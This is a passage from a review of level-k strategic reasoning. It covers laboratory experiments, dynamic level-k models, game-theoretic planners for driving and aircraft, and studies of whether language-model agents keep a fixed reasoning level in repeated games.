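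Gill and Rosokha measured levels in a way closer to how planners use them. Their subjects played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the subjects' group. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

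In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more, so players at level 1 and above all defect, and we can't tell from a person's choice how deeply they reason. Over several rounds, cooperating can earn more because it may lead the other player to cooperate too. Gill and Rosokha therefore define levels over strategies for the whole repeated game.

The data came from 394 students at Purdue University, who each played 25 of these repeated games with randomly changing partners. At the start of each game, each student chose one of ten strategies for a computer to carry out. The options included always defecting, always cooperating, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. The students had practised beforehand by playing both sides themselves and testing strategies against each other.

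In the first and last games, the students also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy, and earned more if they were accurate. The first time, this request came as a surprise after they had chosen, so that it could not influence their choice. Gill and Rosokha then classified each student as follows:

- **Level 0** picks one of the ten strategies at random. It serves only as a starting point, and no student could be classified as level-0.
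- **Level 1** has beliefs close to an even spread over the ten strategies, and chooses a strategy close to the best response to those beliefs.
- **Level 2** has beliefs close to some mixture of strategies that a level-1 player might choose, and again comes close to best responding.

Closeness is the share of the best possible payoff that a student gives up, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Almost nobody fits either level under a very strict limit, and almost everybody fits both under a very loose one, so Gill and Rosokha chose the limit that put the most students in exactly one level. This was 11.3 percent for the first game and 11.8 percent for the last.

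Students' stated beliefs are needed to identify their levels because different levels can choose the same strategy. When joint cooperation pays only 32, always defecting is the best response both to random opponents (level 1) and to opponents who always defect (level 2). One student who chose it was certain that everyone else would always defect, which fits level 2. Another also chose it but expected half the others to always defect and half to cooperate until provoked, which fits neither level.

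| Classification | First game (%) | Twenty-fifth game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only level 1 | 14.7 | 7.6 |
| Only level 2 | 20.1 | 32.7 |
| Either level | 34.5 | 25.6 |
| Neither level | 30.7 | 34.1 |

Among students who fitted exactly one level, the chance of being at level 2 was 22 percentage points higher in the last game than in the first, after adjusting for characteristics such as test scores and personality. The shift remained when Gill and Rosokha assigned students who fitted both levels to the one that matched their beliefs more closely. Under this rule, the share of students at level 1 fell from 41.6 to 28.9 percent, and the share at level 2 rose from 27.7 to 37.1 percent. The shift also remained when they removed the limit on how far a student's beliefs could be from a level and gave every student the better-fitting one.

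Students who scored higher on a test of visual patterns were also more likely to be level-2. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance by 9 percentage points. Experience had about the same effect on high and low scorers. In the experiment by Georganas and colleagues, however, tests of this kind mostly failed to predict levels. The results may differ because Gill and Rosokha used beliefs as well as choices, which should give a less noisy measure of a student's level.

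A higher level did not make people consistently more aggressive or more cooperative. When the payoff for joint cooperation was 32, level-2 students chose the always-defect strategy 84 percent of the time. When it was 48, none of them chose a strategy that starts by defecting, and 36 percent chose to always cooperate. A planner that treats one level as the aggressive type in every situation would mispredict these choices.

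These figures describe the whole group, so they do not show which students changed category. The combined share of students who fitted only level 2 or neither level grew by 16 percentage points, so at least 16% of students, or about 63, must have changed. Many more could have changed if some moved up while others moved down.

The shift could also mean either that students learned to reason a step further or that they only learned how other Purdue students play. By the last game, each student had watched 24 partners and could have noticed that people do not pick strategies at random. The number of students in groups with nearly even beliefs fell from 187 to 113. If most partners used strategies that a level-1 player might choose, a student who had only learned what people do would look like a level-2 player without having taken an extra step of reasoning. In a new game, that student might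 go back to level 1, while someone who had learned to reason a step further might start at level 2. Gill and Rosokha leave a model of how players update their beliefs to later work.

The experiment cannot show whether levels change within one encounter, because the students could not switch strategy once a game had begun. Gill and Rosokha cite evidence that people who choose round by round use a similar mix of strategies. This supports using the method to describe the group, but individuals might still switch strategy during a game.

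### How far the results carry over to driving

There is almost no direct evidence on whether drivers keep the same level. Tian and colleagues assumed in their simulator study that each person's level was constant, and the highway recordings that Albaba and Yildiz used each cover one trip along one stretch of road. Nobody seems to have published a proper test, which would put the same people through several merges and crossings, estimate each person's level in each one, and check whether a person's estimates agree more often than expected by chance.

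Most laboratory experiments compare separate games, often with different rules or payoffs, whereas most planners need a level to last only for one encounter. A student who changes level between a guessing game and an undercutting game might still keep one level while merging into traffic. The closest laboratory parallel is a race game in which two players take turns. As experienced players saw more of their opponent's moves, they got better at judging whether the opponent was experienced too. They were also more willing to risk losing for a higher payoff if the opponent had made a clear mistake earlier. People can therefore revise their view of an opponent partway through a game and act on it, but these players had more time to think than a driver does.

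A driver's reasoning level probably varies between traffic situations, as people's levels do between different kinds of game. Students' levels in one simple game did not carry over to another that they played the same day, and a roundabout and a motorway merge have less in common than those games did. A planner that has classified a driver as level-2 at a roundabout should therefore not assume that the same driver will be level-2 at a merge.

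It is less certain whether a population keeps the same mix of levels across games. Cooper and colleagues fitted their model to four kinds of game and predicted the group's choices well in the fifth, even though few individuals kept one level. But in Georganas and colleagues' guessing games, the estimated share of level-0 players ranged from 1 to 43 percent. Recordings of the same manoeuvre would be a safer basis for a planner's starting belief than laboratory averages.

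Another difference is that most laboratory subjects are new to the game, while most drivers have merged thousands of times. If 24 games are enough to shift a group from level 1 towards level 2, the levels of first-time players are weak evidence of experienced drivers' levels, and a weak reason to limit a planner to level 2. Drivers may also have formed habits that keep their levels steadier than those of students playing an unfamiliar game.

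Some people may also be steadier than others. Gill and Rosokha describe work by Hyndman and colleagues, who asked people about their beliefs in a series of one-shot games. People whose beliefs stayed at the same level from game to game had level-1 beliefs, while those whose beliefs changed level tended to be at higher levels. If drivers behave the same way, a planner could rely on a level-1 estimate for longer than on a level-2 estimate. At an intersection where level-1 drivers yield and level-2 drivers go, the drivers who had been going first would then be the most likely to change.

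## Models in which the reasoning level changes

The experiments suggest that many people change level when the game changes, and that groups move to higher levels with practice. Several models are meant to represent these changes, but they differ in what changes. An agent may keep its level and revise only its beliefs about others, or it may play a new level after each repetition of a game, at different stakes, or partway through an encounter. Three of these models are called "dynamic level-k", although they work quite differently.

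### Beliefs that change while the level stays fixed

In the plain level-k model, a level-2 player is certain that the opponent is level-1. If the opponent then makes a move that no level-1 player would make, the player's belief cannot account for it. Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, avoid this problem by building on the cognitive hierarchy model, where a player allows for every level below its own. In their dynamic cognitive hierarchy model, each player keeps one level throughout the game but updates its beliefs after every move. Once the opponent has made the moves h, a level-k player believes that the opponent is level j with probability

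νₖ(j | h) = f(j) Pⱼ(h) / Σᵢ f(i) Pᵢ(h).

Here f(j) is the share of people at level j, Pⱼ(h) is the probability that a level-j opponent would have made those moves, and the sum covers all levels below k. This is Bayes' rule again, but now every player from level 2 upwards uses it. Level-0 players choose at random on every turn, so every history is possible.

The centipede game illustrates the effect of updating. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (Ho and Su, 2010) describes a version in which players A and B alternate turns, starting with A and a pot of $5. Each player has two turns. On each turn, a player can take 80 percent of the pot and end the game, leaving the other player 20 percent, or pass, which doubles the pot. If B passes on the last turn, A gets $64 and B gets $16. B would earn $32 by taking on that turn, so A should take on the turn before, and the same reasoning leads back to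 A taking $4 on the first turn. In experiments, only about 6 percent of people take the money immediately.

Suppose both players have passed once, and A can now take $16. Passing gives A $8 if B then takes and $64 if B passes. A is level-2 and initially assigned a probability of 0.4 to B being level-0 and 0.6 to B being level-1. If B is level-1, B passes on its first turn and takes on its second.

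- **Without updating.** B passes again with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Passing is therefore worth $19.20 to A, so A passes.
- **With updating.** A level-0 B would have passed the first time only half the time, so the probability of level 0 falls from 0.4 to 0.25. B now passes with probability 0.125, and passing is worth only $15, so A takes.

A is at level 2 in both cases, but one observed move has changed its action.

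The model lets players' beliefs about others change but still assumes that each player's level is fixed. Lin and Palfrey prove that once a player rules out a level, that level never becomes possible again. Someone who changed level partway through would therefore look like a level-0 player, because only random choice could have produced the whole history of play.

Lin and Palfrey's main test relies on random level-0 play differing between two versions of the same game. Suppose A and B each write down in advance when they would take, instead of moving in turn. A level-0 B picks at random from three plans (take on the first turn, take on the second, never take), and so passes the first time with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. In the example, A's probability that B is level 0 then falls only to 0.31, passing is worth $16.60, and A passes. Standard theory treats the two versions as equivalent.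 Lin and Palfrey show that, under the model, play in a wide class of centipede games should end earlier when players move in turn. Bernardo García-Pola and colleagues had already run both versions of four such games. The effect appeared in the three games where the model predicts it and not in the fourth.

This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to the data, although some rival models also predict differences between the two versions. Lin (2024) then designed a new experiment with two equivalent versions of another game, and the difference in how people played them again matched the model.

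That game, called dirty faces, adds private information. In the two-player version, each player sees the other's face but not their own, and both hear that at least one face is dirty. A player who sees a clean face can infer that their own is dirty and should say so at once. If the other player stays silent, your face is probably dirty, but they may instead have seen a clean face and failed to make the inference. Their silence is evidence about both your face and their level. Similarly, a driver who slows down may be giving way or may have seen a pedestrian. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) fitted the model to data from an earlier dirty-faces experiment. The model did significantly better than the version without updating, and about as well as a quantal response equilibrium, which has no levels.

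Updating adds no new parameters to the cognitive hierarchy model, but it adds computation. A level-3 player has to work out how a level-2 player's beliefs would change after each possible move. Two cars with six actions each can produce about 60 million histories in five steps, so a planner would have to summarise the history.

### Levels that change between repetitions

Ho and Su's dynamic level-k model does the reverse. It lets a player change level, but only between one game and the next. Each player counts how often opponents have used each level. Let Nₖ(t) be the count for level k after round t. If the latest opponent played level k, then

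Nₖ(t) = Nₖ(t − 1) + 1,

and the other counts stay the same. The player's belief that the next opponent will play level k is Nₖ(t) divided by the sum of all the counts. The player then chooses whichever level earns the most against that belief.

Each player starts with a weight of β on a single level, and these starting levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ. If β is small, experience soon outweighs the first guess, and if it is infinite, the player never changes level. Unlike in the cognitive hierarchy model, players can choose any level and may know that some opponents reason more deeply than they do. The model therefore assumes neither a fixed level nor a limit on reasoning capacity.

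In Ho and Su's version of the centipede game, level-0 players always pass. A level-1 player in A's position passes both times, hoping for $64. If b is the probability that B passes on the last turn, A does better to take $16 when

16 > 64b + 8(1 − b),

which means b is below 1/7. If no opponent ever passes on the last turn, A's belief in level 0 after t rounds is β/(β + t), and it takes 6β rounds to fall to 1/7. Each further level takes seven times as long to disappear as the one before, so with β = 1 the next would take another 42 rounds. If players remembered only the latest round, one round per level would be enough.

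Ho and Su fitted the model to centipede games that students had played nine or ten times each. For students at Caltech, the estimated β was 0.25, which means that level-1 players move up after two rounds. The model fitted significantly better than one with fixed levels, but it gave the typical outcome only about 3 percent more probability and still had to allow a 29 percent chance that an outcome was random. For students at a community college, the estimated β was so high that nobody would change level within ten rounds, and the two models fitted equally well. Ho and Su scored the models on the same games they had used to fit them, so the small gain at Caltech might not appear in new data. The published version, *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (2013), also applies the model to two bargaining experiments.

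Ho and Su considered letting players learn within a game but decided against it. In their model, seeing A pass would make B think that A is at a low level, so B would pass more often than people do. In the earlier example from the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model, a pass made the opponent look more sophisticated. The models disagree because level-0 players always pass in Ho and Su's model but take half the time in the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model. Similarly, what a planner should infer from another driver's cooperative move depends on the level-0 policy the planner assumes.

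In Ho, Park and Su's *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games*, both the player's reasoning level and the level-0 behaviour can change. In the earlier example of a second round of Nagel's guessing game, a player who stays at level 1 guesses 24.5 because the level-0 behaviour has changed. A player who also rises to level 2 guesses 16.3. Ho, Park and Su call a change in level-0 behaviour "adaptive learning" and a change in reasoning level "sophisticated learning".

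Adaptive and sophisticated learning both mattered in guessing games, but only adaptive learning was significant in a game where competing firms choose how much to produce, and only sophisticated learning was significant in an auction. Players can therefore change their behaviour a great deal without changing level. An earlier version of the model, in Park's *Essays on Bounded Rationality in Games and Markets* (2014), allows fractional levels, so a first-round guess of 27 would be roughly level 1.5. It described repeated guessing games better than simpler versions that left out one or both kinds of learning.

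These models would be awkward to use in traffic because they require repeated encounters. Also, according to Köprülü and Yıldız, the many-player version assumes that all of an agent's opponents have the same level.

### Levels that depend on what is at stake

Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, try to explain where a person's level comes from. In their model, people act as if they reason one step at a time and take step k only if

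value of step k > cost of step k.

The costs reflect a person's ability, and the values come from the payoffs. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* builds on the model to predict how long people take to decide. It describes the value of another step as essentially the largest improvement in payoff that the step could bring.

Suppose each step of reasoning lowers a driver's payoff at the unsignalled intersection by 5. If the driver's reasoning points to going, another step could reveal that the other driver will go too. Yielding would then give a payoff of 1 instead of −10, so the step could gain the driver up to 11. If the reasoning points to yielding, another step could at best raise the payoff from 0 to 3. The driver therefore takes another step only when the reasoning points to going. If the level-0 driver always goes, the level-1 driver yields, so the reasoning stops at level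 1.

Higher stakes lead to deeper reasoning only if they raise the value of the next step. Making a crash ten times worse raises the value of the first step to 101, but the second is still worth only 3, which is too little to make it worth taking. But if the driver is in a hurry and crossing first is worth 8, the second step becomes worth taking.

The level a person plays also depends on the opponent. Someone who has worked out three steps but thinks the other driver stops at level 1 will play level 2. The model therefore does not assume that a person's level carries over to other games, stakes or opponents. But it describes how people first respond to a game, so it does not explain how a driver changes level during a merge.

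Alaoui and Penta calibrated the model against experimental data, and experiments in which depth of reasoning changed with incentives broadly support it. Predicting an individual driver is much harder. A planner would need to know the driver's beliefs about the planner and the driver's cost for each step of reasoning, in the same units as the payoffs. Nobody can observe these costs on the road. *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) gives the conditions under which a decision to stop thinking can be represented as weighing costs against benefits.

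### Switching when a conflict persists

Engineers have used simpler rules to let levels change within an encounter. Musavi, Manzoor and Yildiz (2018), in *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, simulated 188 piloted aircraft and three unmanned ones, with starting positions taken from real traffic over Colorado. A level-0 pilot flies straight towards the destination. Musavi and colleagues trained level-1 and level-2 policies by reinforcement learning, and pilots at these levels follow this procedure:

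1. If no conflict lies ahead, keep the current level.
2. If one does, act according to the current level and check again.
3. If the conflict is still there, switch level with a probability of 50 percent.

Musavi and colleagues stop at level 2, partly because training higher levels takes a lot of computation. In their main simulations, 10 percent of pilots are level-0, 60 percent start at level 1 and 30 percent at level 2. They took these shares from laboratory experiments and warn that real pilots may differ.

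The first test of the idea used 5,000 random encounters between two piloted aircraft. When both pilots had the same fixed level and could see 10 nautical miles, they came closer than the rules allow in 41.2 percent of encounters. When one was exactly one level above the other, the rate was 11.9 percent. In encounters where some manoeuvre could have kept the aircraft apart, switching levels lowered the rate from 11.1 to 2.6 percent.

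Switching has to be random because if both pilots always switched, two level-1 pilots would become two level-2 pilots and then two level-1 pilots again. When each pilot switches with a probability of one-half, there is a 50% chance that exactly one does, which leaves them at different levels. Pilots look 20 seconds ahead and decide every five seconds, so they get about three chances to switch. After three chances, one matched pair in eight would still be matched.

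All the evidence comes from simulation, so the result does not show that real pilots change level. It does not show that levels matter here either, because a conflict might also go away if one pilot picked a different manoeuvre at random. The rule lets a pilot's level change during an encounter but keeps the two policies fixed. It takes very little computation, and its only new parameter is the switching probability, which Musavi and colleagues set by hand.

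### Choosing a level every half second

In "Act to Reason", Köprülü and Yıldız train a driver to choose a level as if it were a driving action. The training has two stages:

1. Train level-1, level-2 and level-3 driving policies in the usual way, each among drivers one level lower.
2. Train a selector in traffic where every other car has a random level from 0 to 3. Every half second the selector picks level 1, 2 or 3, and that level's policy picks the driving action.

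The selector learns by deep Q-learning, choosing levels instead of driving actions, so the target for Q(s, k) is r + 0.95 max Q(s′, k′), where k and k′ are levels. Its inputs are the positions and relative speeds of the nearest cars, its own speed and lane, and the distance to the end of the merging lane. It has no memory and does not estimate a level for any car, so it can handle crowded traffic.

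Köprülü and Yıldız used 45 minutes of driving recordings from Interstate 80 near San Francisco to set up a realistic merge, including the road layout and typical speeds and gaps. For example, simulated cars start within about 2 metres per second of a typical speed, which is 9.78 metres per second on the main road. But they did not compare the simulated drivers' choices with those of the recorded drivers, so the recordings give no evidence that people switch levels in this way.

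Instead, they counted crashes in 1,050 simulated runs for each setting, with 4 to 28 cars. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the test driver crashed.

| Other drivers | Level-1 driver | Level-2 driver | Level-3 driver | Switching driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level lower | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | – |
| Same type as the test driver | 20.7 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Mixed levels, 0 to 3 | 37.1 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

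Fixed-level drivers did much worse among drivers of their own level than among those they had trained with. In mixed traffic, the switching driver crashed in about 16 runs, compared with 41 for the best fixed-level driver. The difference is too large to be chance, but the comparison favours the switching driver because only its selector had trained in mixed traffic. A fairer comparison would be with a single driving policy trained directly in that traffic, without levels. In the drone pursuit of Kalanther and colleagues, such a policy did about as well as a learned selector.

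Köprülü and Yıldız also see the low crash rates as a sign that switching makes traffic more realistic. But safer drivers don't necessarily behave more like humans, and one crash in 80 merges is still a far higher rate than on real roads.

The switching driver also keeps more of the fixed-model assumption than its name suggests. If q(k | s) is the probability that the selector picks level k in state s, the driver takes action a with probability

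π(a | s) = Σₖ q(k | s) πₖ(a | s).

q and the level policies stay fixed after training, so the driver's overall policy does too, even though its level can change twice a second. Another planner could treat it as an ordinary driver with a single fixed policy, provided that policy was in the planner's library.

Training the selector took about three hours on a laptop processor, in addition to about seven and a half hours for the three driving policies. During an encounter, the selector adds only one pass through a small neural network per decision.

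### When both sides adapt

A planner that changes its own level may not expect other agents to change theirs. Köprülü and Yıldız's selector learned among drivers who kept the same level throughout each run. In Musavi and colleagues' simulations, pilots switch levels without predicting whether the other pilot will also switch. Ho and Su's players judge their next opponent by what past opponents did, even though the model implies that those opponents are learning too.

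Suppose A and B are both level-1 drivers who meet at the intersection every morning. On the first morning both yield. Each concludes that the other is level-1 and moves up to level 2, so on the second morning both go and crash. Each now concludes that the other is level-2, moves up to level 3, and yields. Each driver keeps choosing the right response to what the other did the morning before, but it fails because the other has also changed level.

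After the first morning, A might predict that B will rise to level 2 and so go straight to level 3. If B does rise to level 2, B crosses and A yields. But if B makes the same prediction about A, both reach level 3 and wait. If both anticipate one step further, both go. The prediction fails whenever both drivers add the same number of steps.

This regress is a bigger problem in some games than in others. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) studied two-player games with random payoffs. The players took turns choosing the best response to each other's last move, a process that either settles on an equilibrium or repeats in a cycle. When each player had ten actions and their interests were strongly opposed, only 2.7 percent of games had no cycles.

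Pangallo and colleagues then simulated six ways of learning in games with 20 actions. The more a game's best responses ran in cycles, the less often any of the six converged. In one of them, each player tried to pre-empt the other's next move, assuming that the other was not doing the same. Even this way of learning often failed to converge in games with many cycles.

The intersection game is much easier because the drivers' interests largely agree. If they revise their choices in turn, they settle immediately, with one going and the other yielding. They fall into the loop only because they revise at the same moment. A pursuit is more like the games with opposed interests, where taking turns often does not help.

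A planner could instead model the other agent's learning. To predict a driver B who is estimating A's level, A has to track B's belief. With two possible levels and probabilities in steps of 1 percent, that belief can take 101 values, which is manageable. If B is also tracking A's belief, A needs a probability for each of those 101 values. Even in steps of 1 percent, there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to assign those probabilities.

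The dynamic cognitive hierarchy model ends the regress because each player thinks only about lower levels. Level-1 players never update their beliefs, and level-2 players update only their beliefs about opponents who don't. Level-3 players can foresee how a level-2 player's beliefs will change, and so on. A planner built this way would model others who learn, but two level-3 players would still misjudge each other because neither allows for an opponent at its own level.

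Predicting how others learn also gives a planner a reason to teach them. Suppose B learns by a rule like Ho and Su's and starts with a weight of 1 on A being a driver who yields, so B goes. If A goes too, they crash, and B then thinks there is an even chance that A will go the next day. That is well above the threshold of 3/14, so B yields from then on. The crash leaves A 11 worse off than yielding would have, but A gains 2 on every later morning and is ahead after six. With a crash payoff of −100, getting ahead takes 51 mornings, and a planner that looks far enough ahead would still choose to crash. If B is also planning to teach A to yield, they keep crashing. A planner that models learning therefore needs a separate limit on risk, such as the 1 percent limit that Li and colleagues place on each plan, which would rule out the first crash however much A could gain later.

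## Whether language-model agents keep the same reasoning level

Language models now make strategic decisions, for instance when they negotiate or buy things for someone. Researchers also use them as cheap substitutes for people in experiments. Whether a model keeps one reasoning level matters for both uses. An opponent who works out a model's fixed level can exploit it, and a model with a fixed level will mislead researchers if the people it replaces would have changed theirs.

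A language model's weights don't change during a game, so it follows a single policy throughout. Under that policy, it can still switch between reasoning levels, as the driver in Köprülü and Yıldız's model does.

### Reading a level from a model's answers

The simplest method converts a choice into a level. For a guess g in the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, uses

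k = log(g/50) / log(2/3).

The formula assumes that level-0 players guess 50 on average, so a guess of 33.3 gives level 1, a guess of 20 gives level 2.3, and a guess of 0 has no finite level. One of the Qwen 2.5 models guessed 44.44 almost every time, which gives level 0.3. But 44.44 is also 100 × (2/3)², the guess of a level-2 player who starts from 100.

A second method asks a model the same question many times and estimates what share of the answers fits each level. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, collected 100 answers from each model. Because each set of answers comes from one model with some randomness in its output, the estimated shares do not describe a mixture of types, as they might if the answers came from 100 people.

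A third method is to read what the model writes before it answers. If it predicts that its opponent will play the level-2 action, its reasoning is at level 3. The written reasoning may not be how the model reached its answer, but researchers can at least check whether it agrees with that answer.

### Contributions that do not fall

The main evidence that language models keep one reasoning level comes from Po Han Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026). Teo tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in 360 settings. These combined six model sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, five degrees of randomness, two levels of numerical precision, versions with and without training to follow instructions, and three wordings of the task.

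In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 on each token, but all four earn 32 a round if everyone contributes everything, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. People usually start by contributing about half. In the data Teo used, from 96 people in St. Gallen, contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Among the language models, average contributions instead rose for every model size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions fell in only a few settings, all with the 3-billion-parameter model.

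Two further tests varied what the models were told about the end of the game. The largest instruction-trained model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model contributed its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings. Teo concludes that training associates a reasoning level with a type of game, and that the model retrieves this level and keeps it without reasoning about the current round.

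The public goods game is a weak test of whether agents keep the same reasoning level. Players at level 1 and above would all contribute nothing, just as they would all make the same choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Therefore, neither falling contributions by people nor steady contributions by a model show whether the player's level changed.

A model whose contributions stay steady may still be responding to the other players. When the prompt stated how much the others would give, the largest model gave roughly half a token more for each extra token they gave, much as many people do. Suppose four players each give 6 tokens plus half of what the others gave on average in the previous round. If they start at 10, their contributions rise to 11, then 11.5, and level off at 12, although every player responds to the others in every round.

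Teo's other game, guessing two-thirds of the average, lasted only one round, so it cannot show whether an agent keeps the same level from round to round. The results also come from one model family, as Teo acknowledges, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### Defecting only in the last round

Some stronger models do react to the final round. Affonso tested 25 models, including several from early 2026, on games such as a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and stayed above 54 percent through the ninth, but never cooperated in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped cooperating completely in the last round. Teo suggests that the ability to react to the final round may appear only in models larger than those in the Qwen test.

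Size or general ability cannot be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, which would be a difference in payoffs rather than reasoning level, but does not rule out that it fails to reason backward from the last round. The strongest models played each fixed opponent only once per game, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

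Last-round defection shows that a model takes into account which round it is in, but not that its level changes. Suppose each player earns 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player earns nothing. If a level-0 player uses tit-for-tat in a ten-round game, a level-1 player does best by cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting, which earns 32 instead of 30. A level-2 player expects this and defects from the ninth round, and each higher level starts defecting one round earlier. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop in cooperation contradicts the claim that models ignore the round they are in, but it is compatible with a fixed level because a level-1 player would have planned it from the start.

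A model's behaviour can also change between encounters because its developer releases a new version. Affonso found that, across the games that measure cooperation, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano), while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 percent. An opponent that had learned how one version plays could badly mispredict how the next one will.

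### Choosing a level to suit the opponent

Many models change their guesses when the prompt describes a different opponent. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models available in October 2025 play the two-thirds game 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent: humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you". Of these models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AI, typically 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI.

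Several older models behaved like fixed-level players. Whoever their opponents were, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50, Claude 3 Haiku 33 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 22, which are the level-0, level-1 and level-2 guesses. Kim treats adjusting to the opponent as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the newer models have learned to expect deeper reasoning from AI than from people, which would be a change in belief rather than capacity.

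Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar's *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (August 2026) tests adjustment more precisely. It uses four games in which each level, up to 9 or 10, leads to a different action. In one game, two players each pick a whole number from 50 to 70 and earn that many points, plus a bonus of 24 if their number is exactly 2 below the other player's or 8 if it is 1 below. A level-0 player picks 70, and the pick drops by 2 with each level, reaching 50 at level 10.

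A model could get this right by subtracting 2 for each level, without any strategic reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar therefore also designed a game for five players in a ring, where the right choices at levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that keeps subtracting 3 gives 8 at level 4 instead of 18.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro were tested against opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level, and the correct answer was the action a player one level higher would take. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions, which included some errors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using the least noisy histories for the second condition.

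| Game | Level described, Sonnet 4.6 | Level described, other three models | Past actions, all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49.0 | 88.5–91.0 | 80.5–90.5 |
| All-pay auction | 54.0 | 87.5–92.5 | 10.0–18.0 |
| Dividing a prize | 49.0 | 83.5–88.0 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Five-player ring | 41.1 | 71.1–86.7 | 55.0–65.6 |

When the prompt described the level, the models' stated expectations matched their actions at almost every depth. Sonnet's mistakes came from taking too few steps rather than getting a step wrong. Beyond level 4, it usually played one level too low, matching its opponent instead of going one higher. This probably isn't a limit on how deeply it can reason, because the problem begins where the prompts switch from describing the opponent's thinking to giving its level as a number, and Sonnet got 81 percent right in the first game when it had to infer the level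 from past actions.

These models can therefore play at many levels and choose among them when given a description of the opponent. But each trial was a single decision, so the experiment does not show whether they would change level during an encounter.

### Working out the level from past play

The very low scores in two of the games may reflect the scoring method more than an inability to infer an opponent's level. Only the best response to the opponent's most typical action counts as correct, but the opponents make errors, and the best response to the full range of their actions can be different.

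In the auction, both players bid from 0 to 10 and pay their bids. The higher bidder wins 12, or each gets 6 if they tie. Under the formula that generates the histories, a level-1 opponent bids 1 about 67 percent of the time, 2 about 22 percent, and usually more than 2 otherwise. The scoring treats a bid of 2 as correct, but it earns 7.4 on average, while a bid of 3 earns 8.1. All four models were within one level of the "correct" answer in 77 to 90 percent of auction trials, which is consistent with their often choosing the more profitable bid.

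The gap is larger when the players divide a prize of 20. Each demands a share, and if the demands add up to more than 20, the player who asked for less gets 80 percent of its demand and the other gets nothing. Against a level-1 opponent, demanding 18 is scored as correct, though it earns only 5.9 on average. Demanding 15 earns 10.5, so a model that followed its instruction to maximise its payoff would be marked wrong.

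Other studies suggest that models do use what they observe. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, play 15 small games against one another for 30 rounds each. With the basic prompt, which gave no information about the opponent or earlier rounds, a model's estimated level hardly varied from one opponent to another. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of consistent reasoning, but the models had nothing to react to. When the prompt included the history, the average level rose for all six models, from 0.66 to 1.46 for DeepSeek-V3, and varied more between opponents for five of them.

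Those results compare opponents and do not show whether a model keeps the same level across games. The estimates also treat every round as a separate game, so a model that cooperates to keep its partner cooperating can look like a level-0 player. Kader and Lee estimated levels in three kinds of game, and OpenAI's o1-preview generally reasoned more deeply than the other models. The ranking of models may therefore be more stable across games than the ranking of students was in the experiment by Georganas and colleagues, although a model can keep its rank while its level changes.

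Kader and Lee also had groups of 11 copies of the same model play the two-thirds game for ten rounds and see the average after each one. The models moved to higher levels, and reasoning models such as o1-preview, which work through a problem before answering, did so faster than standard ones such as GPT-4. This suggests that language models do revise something during a game, but, as with people, it may be only the starting point of their reasoning. For example, a player who always guesses two-thirds of the last average would seem to reach level 10 by the tenth round.

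People may still adapt better than language models. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), researchers switched the opponent's strategy midway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models detected the switch within a few rounds and changed their play, but they adapted less well than people did.

### Equilibrium choices that need no revision

A model that makes the same choice in every round may have failed to revise its level, or it may be at an equilibrium and have no reason to revise it. Twelve of the models that Kim tested typically guessed 0, the equilibrium, against AI but about 20 against humans, so they were not stuck at the equilibrium. GPT-4.1 Nano typically guessed 0 even against humans, a guess that would almost certainly have lost.

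The difference is harder to see when a model's choices prevent the evidence from appearing. GPT-5 Nano defected in nearly every round of the cooperation games that Affonso used. Always defecting is the equilibrium of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but it earns only 14 points against tit-for-tat, while always cooperating earns 30. If the model defects from the first round on, a tit-for-tat opponent defects in every later round, and the model sees nothing to suggest that cooperating would have earned more.

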